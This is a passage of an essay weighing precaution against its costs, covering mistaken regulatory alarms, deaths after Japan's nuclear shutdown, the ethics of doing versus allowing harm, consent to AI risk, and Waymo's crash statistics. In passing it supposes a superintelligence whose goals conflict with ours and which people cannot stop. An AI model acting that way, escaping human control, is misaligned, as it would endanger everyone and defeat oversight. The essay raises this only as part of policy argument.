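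Hospitals have the same problem, since one specialist may prescribe a drug without hearing about an allergy that another knows of. Harvard researchers reviewed more than 30,000 records from hospitals in New York State and attributed 58 percent of the injuries from medical care to flaws or gaps in administration. About 72 percent involved no error by a doctor. Wiener concludes that reformers should spend less effort on assigning blame and more on getting specialists to share information.

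The victims of side effects are also easy to ignore. Esty credits Graham and Wiener with the idea of the "omitted voice," a group that has no say because the harm to it is spread thinly or falls outside the regulator's mandate. For example, people who live beside a toxic waste site will come to a public meeting about it, but a worker who will fall off a ladder during the clean-up doesn't yet know he has a reason to attend.

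Looking for side effects takes time and money, and meanwhile the target risk continues. Wiener therefore rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects" as rules. He wants regulators to minimize the combined burden of searching for side effects and the harm from those they miss. On this view, an emergency may justify a quick check, while a decision with very high stakes deserves a thorough one.

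Cautious assumptions can make the neglect of countervailing risks worse. To be safe, regulators often estimate the target risk from the most sensitive test animal. If they don't estimate the countervailing risk just as cautiously, they may choose a strict rule that increases the total risk. Wiener would hold both risks to the same standard, as Steel's consistency test does.

There is less agreement on who should weigh the risks. Wiener suggests "primary risk managers" who would coordinate specialist agencies as a family doctor coordinates specialists. Esty finds Graham and Wiener's advice to "treat the whole patient" too abstract to be useful. He prefers Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small group of experts with authority across agencies.

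### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Medicine has reasonably good figures on how often precautions hurt people. The Harvard Medical Practice Study found that care had injured patients in 3.7 percent of hospital stays, and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Across the United States, that would mean more than 150,000 deaths a year, over three times as many as car accidents caused, although many of the patients were old and already very ill. A similar figure for regulation is much harder to produce, because nobody can observe what would have happened under different rules.

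The closest evidence comes from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which used a search and expert interviews to collect 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had overreacted.

A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if authorities had suspected a risk and acted against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later account of the review, that the phrase comes from a climate science scale, where it means 67 to 95 percent. They relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, on national reviews if not, and on journal articles if there were neither.

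Only four of the 88 cases passed. The numbers below come from the full list that Hansen and Tickner published.

| Verdict | Cases | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence indicates that the danger was real | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised a concern but no authority acted | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
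| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at only some of the dangers | Nuclear power, where critics left out radioactive waste |
| Risk-risk tradeoff | 6 | There was a target risk and a countervailing risk | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Authorities acted against a danger that was not there | Saccharin |

In 1977, the United States decided to require a warning label on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it doesn't cause bladder cancer in humans. In 1971, the Department of Agriculture decided that farmers should plant more corn because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to destroy much of the harvest again. The disease did far less damage than it had in 1970.

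The swine flu program of 1976 was the most harmful of the four. A new strain of flu had infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 flu, which killed tens of millions of people, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the program after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

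A mistaken precaution can still be a reasonable decision. If the vaccine caused all six deaths, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have killed about 30 people at the same death rate. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. On deaths alone, the program was worthwhile if it had better than about a 1 in 2,300 chance of preventing an epidemic that size. Officials may still have missed a safer option. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never seriously discussed the idea.

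Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects, is the case most like holding back a new technology. In 1968 American regulators withdrew their approval for irradiated bacon after a review found harm in animals that ate irradiated food, and they approved no further uses until the early 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 concluded that irradiated food was safe at the doses it considered. Meanwhile people fell ill from bacteria that irradiation could have killed. It is hard to say how many of those illnesses approval would have prevented, because many consumers didn't want irradiated food even after it became legal.

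### Cox's objection and the limits of the count

Hansen and colleagues count four false positives among 88 cases and conclude that concerns about false positives are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. Their count can't support that conclusion, because the 88 cases are critics' complaints, not a sample of precautionary rules. The true error rate could be lower than four in 88, since critics presumably picked the worst examples they could find, or higher, if many unnecessary rules attract no attention.

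Hansen and Tickner also write that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, cases where people ignored a real danger. But their review didn't count false negatives. They cite an earlier collection of cases from the European Environment Agency, which contains only false negatives. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received no suitable ones, which is weak evidence for Hansen and Tickner's view.

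The standard for a false positive is also very hard to meet. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A harmless chemical could therefore stay in the "jury is still out" group for decades. If regulators had acted in all 32 of those cases and every danger had proved imaginary, there would be 36 false positives rather than four.

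Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects to the "real" label. He thinks testing the record of precaution is an excellent idea, but he argues that Hansen and colleagues used questionable criteria and called many highly uncertain risks real. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately high estimates as true values, and statistical links between an exposure and a disease as proven causes. For dioxin, a toxic pollutant, they took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence of danger. Cox says that someone using such criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real.

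Cox's point about high estimates is the most damaging, because it means the test is circular. If a cautious assumption led a regulator to act, the same assumption can't later show that the regulator was right. But Cox only identifies a way the review could have missed false positives and doesn't establish how many it missed. Some of the 28 real risks, such as lung cancer from secondhand smoke, rest on much firmer evidence. Hansen and Tickner later conceded that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently but remained confident that genuine false positives are rare.

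Even a perfect count of false positives would not measure all the harm that precaution does. A precaution can hurt people even when the risk it targets is real, as airbags do. Precaution can also do harm without a government restriction. No government restricted the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated during the scare over it.

### Whether regulators could have avoided the tradeoffs

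Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, therefore examined each alleged tradeoff separately, asking why regulators had acted, why a countervailing risk emerged and how it could have been avoided. Several cases came from Graham and Wiener's book, including chlorinated water and fuel economy.

They accepted only a few cases as true tradeoffs. In some cases the countervailing risk had never appeared, and in many a safer alternative was available when regulators made the decision. They argue that regulators could often have foreseen the problem by assessing side effects in advance or consulting more of the people affected.

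Nitrites in bacon and ham prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, but they can also form substances that cause cancer. Banning nitrites in the 1970s would have lowered the risk of cancer and raised the risk of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the cancer-causing reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing substances. The meat industry eventually cut the nitrite left in its products to a fifth of the earlier level without weakening the protection against botulism. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the combination of less nitrite and the added compound was risk-superior.

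The article started an exchange in the same issue of the *Journal of Risk Research*. Graham and Wiener (2008) replied with a comment under the same title. Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener (2008) wrote a rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*.

How often precaution creates another risk depends largely on whether avoidable tradeoffs count. Hansen and colleagues treat a safer alternative as a reason to doubt that a case is a real tradeoff. But if the regulator doesn't choose the alternative, the countervailing risk still hurts people, and Wiener's account of divided agencies explains why regulators so often fail to choose it. Avoidable tradeoffs are a reason to choose precautions more carefully, and they are a reason to reject precaution only if there is reason to think regulators won't take that care.

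Both sides advise regulators to look for side effects beforehand and to prefer options that lower both risks. They disagree mainly about how much to worry in the meantime.

### Cold-weather deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan closed its reactors, and by May 2012 none was running. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimates how many people died because electricity then became more expensive. The paper notes that governments give up nuclear power for many reasons, several of which are rooted in the precautionary principle.

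The researchers used differences between Japan's ten electricity regions. Each region had a single supplier for households, and the government had to approve its prices. Some suppliers had relied on nuclear power for as much as 44 percent of their electricity, while others had used none, so prices rose by very different amounts when fossil fuels replaced it. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose 38 percent in the Tokyo region and 33 percent in Hokkaido, but only 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. Suppliers had to justify increases by their costs, so the researchers could treat the increases as independent of household demand.

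The study used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities. Households cut their electricity use one or two months after a price increase, especially in winter. Most Japanese homes outside the north use electricity for heating, so using less of it meant colder rooms. The study then compared deaths at different temperatures and prices, controlling for factors such as regional and seasonal differences in energy use and the energy-saving habits that followed the earthquake. Very cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive.

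They estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the 21 cities, which contain 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be more than 4,500.

For comparison, the researchers cite a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a research brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi on an earlier version of the study, adds an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, for a total of 1,362. That is slightly more than the estimated deaths in the 21 cities, so the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the whole accident depends on extending the estimate to the rest of Japan. A version of this claim appears in the abstract of the working paper of the same name (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), but not in the 2021 abstract.

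The comparison also doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake. Closing reactors in 2012 could not prevent deaths from the 2011 accident, so the shutdown's benefit depends on how many deaths from later accidents it prevented, which the researchers don't estimate. Counting only deaths, and using the national estimate, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima within four years to be justified. That seems unlikely, though preventing a single much worse accident would also have been enough.

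The figure is approximate for other reasons too. The world oil price peaked at over $100 a barrel in 2012, mainly because of unrest in the Middle East, and this contributed to the higher electricity prices. But the estimate covers only deaths caused by those prices, so it leaves out anyone harmed by smoke from the extra fossil fuel.

This looks like a risk transformation in Graham and Wiener's scheme, because the target risk was radiation near the reactors and the countervailing risk was cold in homes across the country. But it is also partly a harm of cost under Wiener's distinction, because the deaths would not have happened if the replacement power had cost no more than nuclear power. The government could probably have prevented many of the deaths by subsidizing winter electricity while keeping the reactors closed. Taxpayers would then have paid for the extra fuel, which cost about 0.65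 percent of Japan's economic output each year.

### What past precautions can tell us about a new technology

These cases are most useful for the questions they raise. Before restricting a new technology, including AI, a government can ask what people will use instead, who will bear the resulting harm and whether another option would lower both risks.

The cases don't give the probability that a particular warning is false. Most of them concern chemicals, food or medicine. Critics selected many of them, and researchers disagree about how to classify them. The review therefore doesn't show that a warning about AI has a 4 in 88 chance of being a false alarm.

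They are also likely to understate the harm of holding back something new. Neidell and colleagues could find the deaths in Japan because the country stopped using nuclear power it already had, which caused a sudden change in prices. If Japan had never built reactors, electricity might have been just as expensive and homes just as cold, but there would have been no sudden change to study. The main loss from restricting a new technology is this kind of forgone benefit.

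A mistaken ban can also prevent people from discovering the mistake. Saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label while scientists worked out that the results in rats didn't apply to humans. If nobody is allowed to build or test a technology, people can gather much less evidence about its safety, so a ban on it could remain in the "jury is still out" group indefinitely.

The 88 cases also could not have included a catastrophe that killed everyone, because someone had to survive to judge whether the warning was right. The absence of such a catastrophe from the historical record is therefore very weak evidence that warnings of human extinction are false.

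## Whether harms of inaction weigh as much as harms of action

Critics who object that precaution leads to deaths usually count a death that a technology would have prevented the same as a death that it causes. Someone could reject this for several reasons. It may be worse to kill people than to let them die. Some accidents can't be reversed the way a delay can. The people a new technology endangers may never have agreed to the risk. And the evidence for one kind of harm may be much better than the evidence for the other.

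### Doing and allowing

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In a standard example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy person to save five patients who each need an organ, even though refusing means five deaths instead of one. The philosopher Philippa Foot draws the line by asking whether people die from "a sequence that we originate or of one that we allow to continue." If the distinction applies to AI, deaths from a dangerous system might weigh more than the same number of deaths from diseases it would have cured.

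Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* that governments can't rely on a distinction between acts and omissions. They assume, for the sake of argument, that a disputed study is right and that each execution prevents about 18 murders. A government that abolished the death penalty would then be choosing a policy that leads to more deaths. They think it could not excuse that choice by saying that murderers did the killing.

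One argument for weighing a government's harms of inaction as heavily as its harms of action is that a government always has some policy. A private citizen can stay out of other people's affairs, but a government has already made the rules that everyone acts under. If a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbor's air, it has in effect given the factory a right to pollute.

They also consider why people might excuse individuals for failing to help. Harming others usually shows worse character than failing to help them, and a duty to help everyone would leave people little freedom. Neither reason applies well to a government. Officials can't complain, for example, that citizens who ask for protection from domestic violence are restricting the officials' liberty.

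On this view, a government that paused AI development couldn't blame disease alone for the deaths of patients whom AI might have saved, and a government that permitted a catastrophe couldn't put all the blame on the company. Either government would have to show that its policy was better than the alternatives. Sunstein and Vermeule stress that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions doesn't settle which policy is best.

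In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011), the legal scholar Youngjae Lee agrees that governments can't avoid acting, but he thinks Sunstein and Vermeule have attacked the wrong distinction. Foot's distinction depends on who started the sequence that led to the harm, and a person can allow harm by acting as well as by doing nothing. Lee also thinks their argument leads to implausible conclusions. Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 deaths over the following decade to the repeal. Sunstein and Vermeule's argument seems to imply that the government killed those people, and perhaps that it must impose an absurdly low limit.

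Lee doesn't think the distinction between doing and allowing fully excuses governments. A government owes its citizens protection, much as a mother owes it to her children, and a strong enough duty to protect might outweigh a duty not to harm. But he argues that governments must also respect limits on their power, such as the standard of proof in criminal trials. When these two duties conflict, he denies that governments must always save the most lives. *Killing in Good Conscience* makes the related objection that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify any state injustice that promised to prevent more injustice.

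These objections have less force against ordinary regulation. Carol Steiker, a critic of the death penalty, accepts the premise about governments in that setting. In *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, she mainly objects to extending it to punishment, where the state kills on purpose. Neither a government that pauses AI development nor one that lets it continue is trying to kill anyone.

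It is also unclear which AI policies count as doing harm rather than allowing it. A company that builds a system that kills people does harm, but if it never builds the system, it only fails to help people who were already ill. The distinction therefore gives developers a reason for restraint. Its implications for governments are less clear, because a government that permits the system only allows the harm, while one that bans it stops somebody else from helping.

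Stopping a rescue seems worse than failing to attempt one. Cutting a rope that a passer-by has thrown to a drowning man, for example, seems worse than standing and watching. Banning a medical AI system that patients already rely on is close to cutting the rope. Pausing research is less like it, because the system that might help patients does not exist yet. The distinction between harms of action and harms of inaction can therefore count against a government restriction as well as for one.

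### Whether people can undo a delay

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, rejects rules that put the whole burden of proof on one side. He imagines two pesticides, each tested only once. The first looks very likely to cause cancer, while the second shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst about both would control them equally strictly, which makes little sense. Tomasik would estimate the probability that each causes cancer, such as 0.9 and 0.4, and compare the expected harm.

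He still recommends caution about technologies that could transform the world, such as molecular nanotechnology. He argues that "there's no hurry" because people can have the technology for billions of years if it works, while the damage could last indefinitely if it goes wrong.

Humanity may be in no hurry, but someone with a fatal disease is. About 170,000 people die every day, and a cure that arrives next year won't bring them back. Sunstein and Vermeule make a similar point about the death penalty. Some people oppose it because a state can't undo a wrongful execution, and they reply that nobody can undo a murder either.

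Unlike delay, extinction also ends any chance of correcting the mistake. If a delay turns out to be pointless, the survivors can lift it, and later generations will get the cures.

How much a risk of human extinction weighs depends partly on whether possible future people count. On a person-affecting view, people should judge a choice by its effects on those who already exist or will exist regardless of the choice. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the difference with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which means 8,000 expected deaths. One estimate that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers conservative is that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, and counting them raises the expected loss to ten billion lives.

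Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is wary of calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. He has some sympathy for the impersonal view but now considers it an impractical detour, because a threat to everyone alive is reason enough to act.

Delays can be hard to end. The American halt on new uses of food irradiation lasted more than a decade. A worldwide pause in AI development could also outlast the reasons for it, especially if governments had to agree unanimously to lift it.

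Many uses of AI, such as driverless taxis, are easy to stop, so reversibility is a reason for special caution only with systems that people might be unable to shut down or recall. William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years, makes a similar distinction in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He writes that he fears the harms of action more than the harms of inaction, and he considers this appropriate when a failure would be "unrecoverable."

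### Consent to the risk and to the delay

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström compares him to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in 2025 whether to release the model GPT-5. Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk. (OpenAI released the model and it caused no such catastrophe, but 99 out of 100 jumps over the bridge would succeed too.)

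Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), doesn't think this rule works for technologies that affect everyone, because it would let any one person veto them. He asks for democratic consent instead, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He suggests that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

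One reply is that people who die waiting for a cure didn't consent to the delay. If everyone had a veto, a dying patient could block a pause as easily as a healthy person could block a new AI system, so neither policy would survive.

A defender of the consent argument can answer that requiring consent protects people from what others do to them, but doesn't entitle them to help. A surgeon needs your permission to operate, but not to refuse to perform an experimental operation. This answer relies on the distinction between doing and allowing, so it works better for a company that decides not to build something than for a government that forbids it. A government that bans an experimental drug overrules patients who want to take it. But those patients would risk only their own lives, while a company that built superintelligence would also risk the lives of people who would rather wait.

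People also impose small risks on each other all the time. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker points out that anyone who drives to work might run somebody over, and anyone who talks to a stranger might pass on the flu. He concludes that people can't reject AI development merely because it risks the deaths of others, and that they have to argue about the size of the risk.

Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter, and he wouldn't object to a 1 in 10^30 chance of extinction. People disagree widely about where to set the limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He puts his own at 2 percent, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström considers the present risk far above his own limit. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new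 model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Road risks also differ from extinction risks in who controls them. Most people benefit from roads, and voters can change the traffic laws. That is roughly the kind of collective consent Häggström wants for AI. But voters could also consent to a delay, and either vote would bind a minority. That minority would include dying patients if the vote were for delay, or people terrified of the technology if it were against. The consent argument therefore supports deciding collectively more than it supports either outcome.

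Some default must apply until people have voted, and Häggström's is to wait. The best reason for waiting is that people can still choose to go ahead later, although some who would have voted for speed will have died by then. A 2026 paper by Bostrom, which Häggström criticizes, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but even this comparison suggests asking the patient first.

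### Documented and predicted claims

Arguments about AI often mix things that researchers have observed with things they expect. It helps to sort benefits and harms separately.

| | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit** | Waymo's taxis have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers | Superintelligence greatly extends human life |
| **Harm** | A driverless taxi blocked an ambulance in Austin | Superintelligence kills everyone |

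Some claims combine documented results with predictions. In the Swedish lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, Häggström (2025) cites two studies in Nature that suggest AI may diagnose illnesses better than doctors do. Accuracy in a study is a documented result, but longer lives for patients remain a prediction until someone measures them. Similarly, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the probabilities that AI researchers gave in 2022 and 2023 for human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI. Those answers document what the researchers believed, but extinction and disempowerment are still predictions.

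A common mistake is to compare the documented evidence for one's own side with the other side's predictions, which are its weakest evidence. A supporter of AI might cite the crash record of driverless taxis and dismiss the fear of extinction as speculation, while an opponent might cite documented cases of discrimination and dismiss the hope of curing cancer as hype.

The documented evidence may also concern a different decision from the one being considered. A pause in training more powerful systems would leave today's driverless taxis on the road, so their safety record is little help in estimating the harm a pause would cause. It is much more relevant to a ban on the taxis. Similarly, a biased hiring program is a reason to restrict such programs but only weak evidence that a future system might escape human control.

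Demanding documented proof of an extinction risk would be unreasonable, because the proof may be impossible to get. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that a useful model of the danger must be rich enough to include outcomes in which humanity dies out. Rigorous analysis of such a model might be exceedingly difficult, so the danger could be "invisible to existing scientific methods" even if it is real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that people before modern medicine could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. These arguments don't show that extinction is likely, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that none of its scenarios is "a foregone conclusion."

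Predicted benefits are also hard to test, since nobody can run a clinical trial of a drug that doesn't exist yet. It would be inconsistent to accept predicted cures from superintelligence while dismissing predicted disasters from it merely because they are predictions. Both depend on a machine far better than people at science and planning, so someone who doubts that anyone can build one should consider both less likely.

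That doesn't make cures and disasters equally likely. A disaster also requires the machine to have goals that conflict with ours and people to be unable to stop it. Cures require people to keep enough control to use the machine well, and the treatments have to work and reach patients. A critic of a pause can reasonably argue that the conditions for cures are easier to meet. Häggström thinks the prospects for much longer lives look excellent if superintelligence shares human aims, but that it could kill everyone if it doesn't.

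Saunders wants developers to examine harms and benefits with equal rigor and independent reviewers to check the result. He also wants a large margin for error, with benefits perhaps ten times the harms rather than 1.1 times. This margin favors waiting, because a developer must prove much more than someone who wants to wait. That may be reasonable for a system that could kill everyone, but it could keep driverless taxis off the road even if they saved five lives for every one they took.

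Uncertain evidence deserves some weight, whether it concerns the harms of action or of inaction. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that a government shouldn't ignore a significant chance of saving many lives just because people can reasonably question the research. Their example is capital punishment, and Steiker notes that many experts had given powerful reasons not to base policy on the studies linking executions to fewer murders. Anyone who gave those studies much weight could have supported killing prisoners for no benefit.

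### The reversal test and the present pace of AI

People also tend to prefer whatever they already have, partly because of loss aversion. In one study, researchers asked two groups of California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers used to very reliable service, 60 percent chose to keep it, and under 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58 percent chose to keep their existing service, and under 6 percent chose the more reliable one.

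Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe this study in *The Reversal Test* and propose a way to detect such bias. Under their test, someone who thinks that both increasing and decreasing something would be bad should explain why the present level is the best. Their main example is a safe way to raise human intelligence. People who oppose it rarely want to make everyone less intelligent, so they need a reason to think that today's level is ideal.

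The test also applies to the pace of AI development. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a survey question on whether society should speed up AI progress, keep its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Anyone who chose the current rate should be able to explain why slower and faster would both be worse. The present pace depends heavily on competition between companies, and there is no obvious reason competition would produce the best pace for everyone.

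There can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord mention the cost of switching, which may be why the United States hasn't adopted the metric system even though few people doubt it is better. A sudden slowdown in AI could leave half-built data centers idle, and a sudden speedup could require power plants that don't exist yet. But these are mostly one-time costs, so they need to be very large to outweigh a lasting benefit. The world also keeps changing at the present pace of AI development, so if people need time to adjust to new technology, that is a reason to slow down.

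Risk is another possible reason to keep the current pace. Someone might believe that going faster would leave too little time for safety research and that going slower would let a reckless competitor take the lead. Evidence for both claims would answer the challenge. Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty alone isn't enough, since a change may also turn out better than expected.

Bostrom and Ord offer a second version of the test that takes such reasons into account. Suppose a fire destroyed several chip factories and slowed AI development, and the government paid subsidies to restore today's pace. When the factories reopened, the subsidies would push development above that pace. Someone who would then keep the subsidies probably thinks faster is better after all. Someone who would end them is at least consistent, and may have good reasons. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of preference for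 the status quo in the case of human height, because clothes and buildings fit people of today's size. It is less clear what fits today's pace of AI development. Investors' plans may fit it, but laws and schools might work better with a slower pace.

The reversal test works best for small changes. Bostrom and Ord note that a wide range around the current value is more likely to contain the best value than a narrow one, so a person can oppose both an indefinite pause and a doubling of the pace without being biased. That person still has to explain why neither a 10 percent slower pace nor a 10 percent faster one would be an improvement. People who want a pause and people who want to speed up both pass the test, because each group believes that a change in one direction would help.

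## Benefits of AI that have been measured

Researchers have measured some benefits of AI directly, by counting crashes, missed cancers or deaths with and without it. Even a well-measured benefit may not be a reason to reject a particular precaution, though. Three questions help to decide whether it is:

1. Did researchers measure the benefit against a fair comparison? A driverless taxi that stays on quiet streets will crash less often than the average car even if it drives no better.
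2. Would the precaution under discussion have stopped the benefit? A ban on driverless taxis would end their safety benefit, but a pause in training more powerful models would not.
3. Does the precaution destroy the benefit or only postpone it? If a city admits the taxis a year late, later passengers are as safe as they would have been anyway, but someone paralyzed in a crash during that year stays paralyzed.

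### RAND's model of waiting for safer cars

In 2017, there were too few driverless cars on the road to measure their effect on deaths, so Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modeled it. Their report, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, compares allowing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. It covers 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the cars would arrive, spread and improve.

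Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes results from scenarios that compare a permissive policy, which allows the vehicles sooner, with waiting. The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

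A small improvement in car safety matters because so many people die on the roads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in one year. If cars that were 10 percent safer had done a tenth of the driving, they would have prevented about 350 of those deaths. Allowing these cars on the road sooner can also help them improve sooner.

The result depends on the early cars staying on the road, and a bad accident can take them off it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two accidents that helped shut down whole programs. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from the company Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

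The model is now mostly of historical interest, because Kalra and Groves had to assume how safe the cars would be and researchers can now measure this, at least for one company.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's newest available data cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area through June 2026. Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault, and compares its crash rate with a human benchmark, the rate it would expect from human drivers in the same places.

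| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 357 |

The gains vary a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, the numbers were 169 and 88, a much smaller improvement, partly because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers every company reporting driverless crashes, finds a pattern consistent with this. It doesn't use mileage, so it can compare the mix of crashes but not how often they happen.

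Waymo's employees did the analysis, but they used methods from peer-reviewed papers, and the company publishes the data so that others can check it. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the same counties and excludes freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of them are not reported to the police.

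The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is exactly right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo's count could also rise, because the company confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time.

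Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. They read the descriptions of 977 crashes that companies had reported to the federal government between 2021 and 2024, and excluded those too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

Teoh and colleagues found that self-driving cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent). They had 81 percent fewer crashes with nonfatal injuries (68 to 89 percent). The study found no clear improvement in Austin or in collisions with cyclists, but there were only a few crashes in each case.

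The study is a preprint, and it isn't fully independent because it had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. No federal rule requires companies to publish mileage, and other operators release little or none, so the results can't show that any other company's cars are safe. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. That is a benefit if the cars replace human drivers, but it isn't evidence that the cars drive well.

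The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Waymo includes unreported crashes and gives extra weight to the busy areas where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues left out minor Waymo crashes and averaged human driving over the whole urban area. Both methods show a large reduction, but Waymo's cars prevent about six injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco by the company's numbers and about one by Teoh and colleagues'.

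Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several other objections from critics. Some argue that it is unfair to compare new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, since the result may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

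A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis should compare them with all its current drivers, including those who are distracted or drunk. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to ride in one should expect a smaller safety gain than that comparison suggests.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall safety figures can be used for public relations and to play down unusual failures and traffic jams. Crash counts leave out the harm caused when a stopped driverless taxi delays an ambulance.

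Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show how many deaths they prevent. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. A local news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a motorcyclist who hit the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car struck him.

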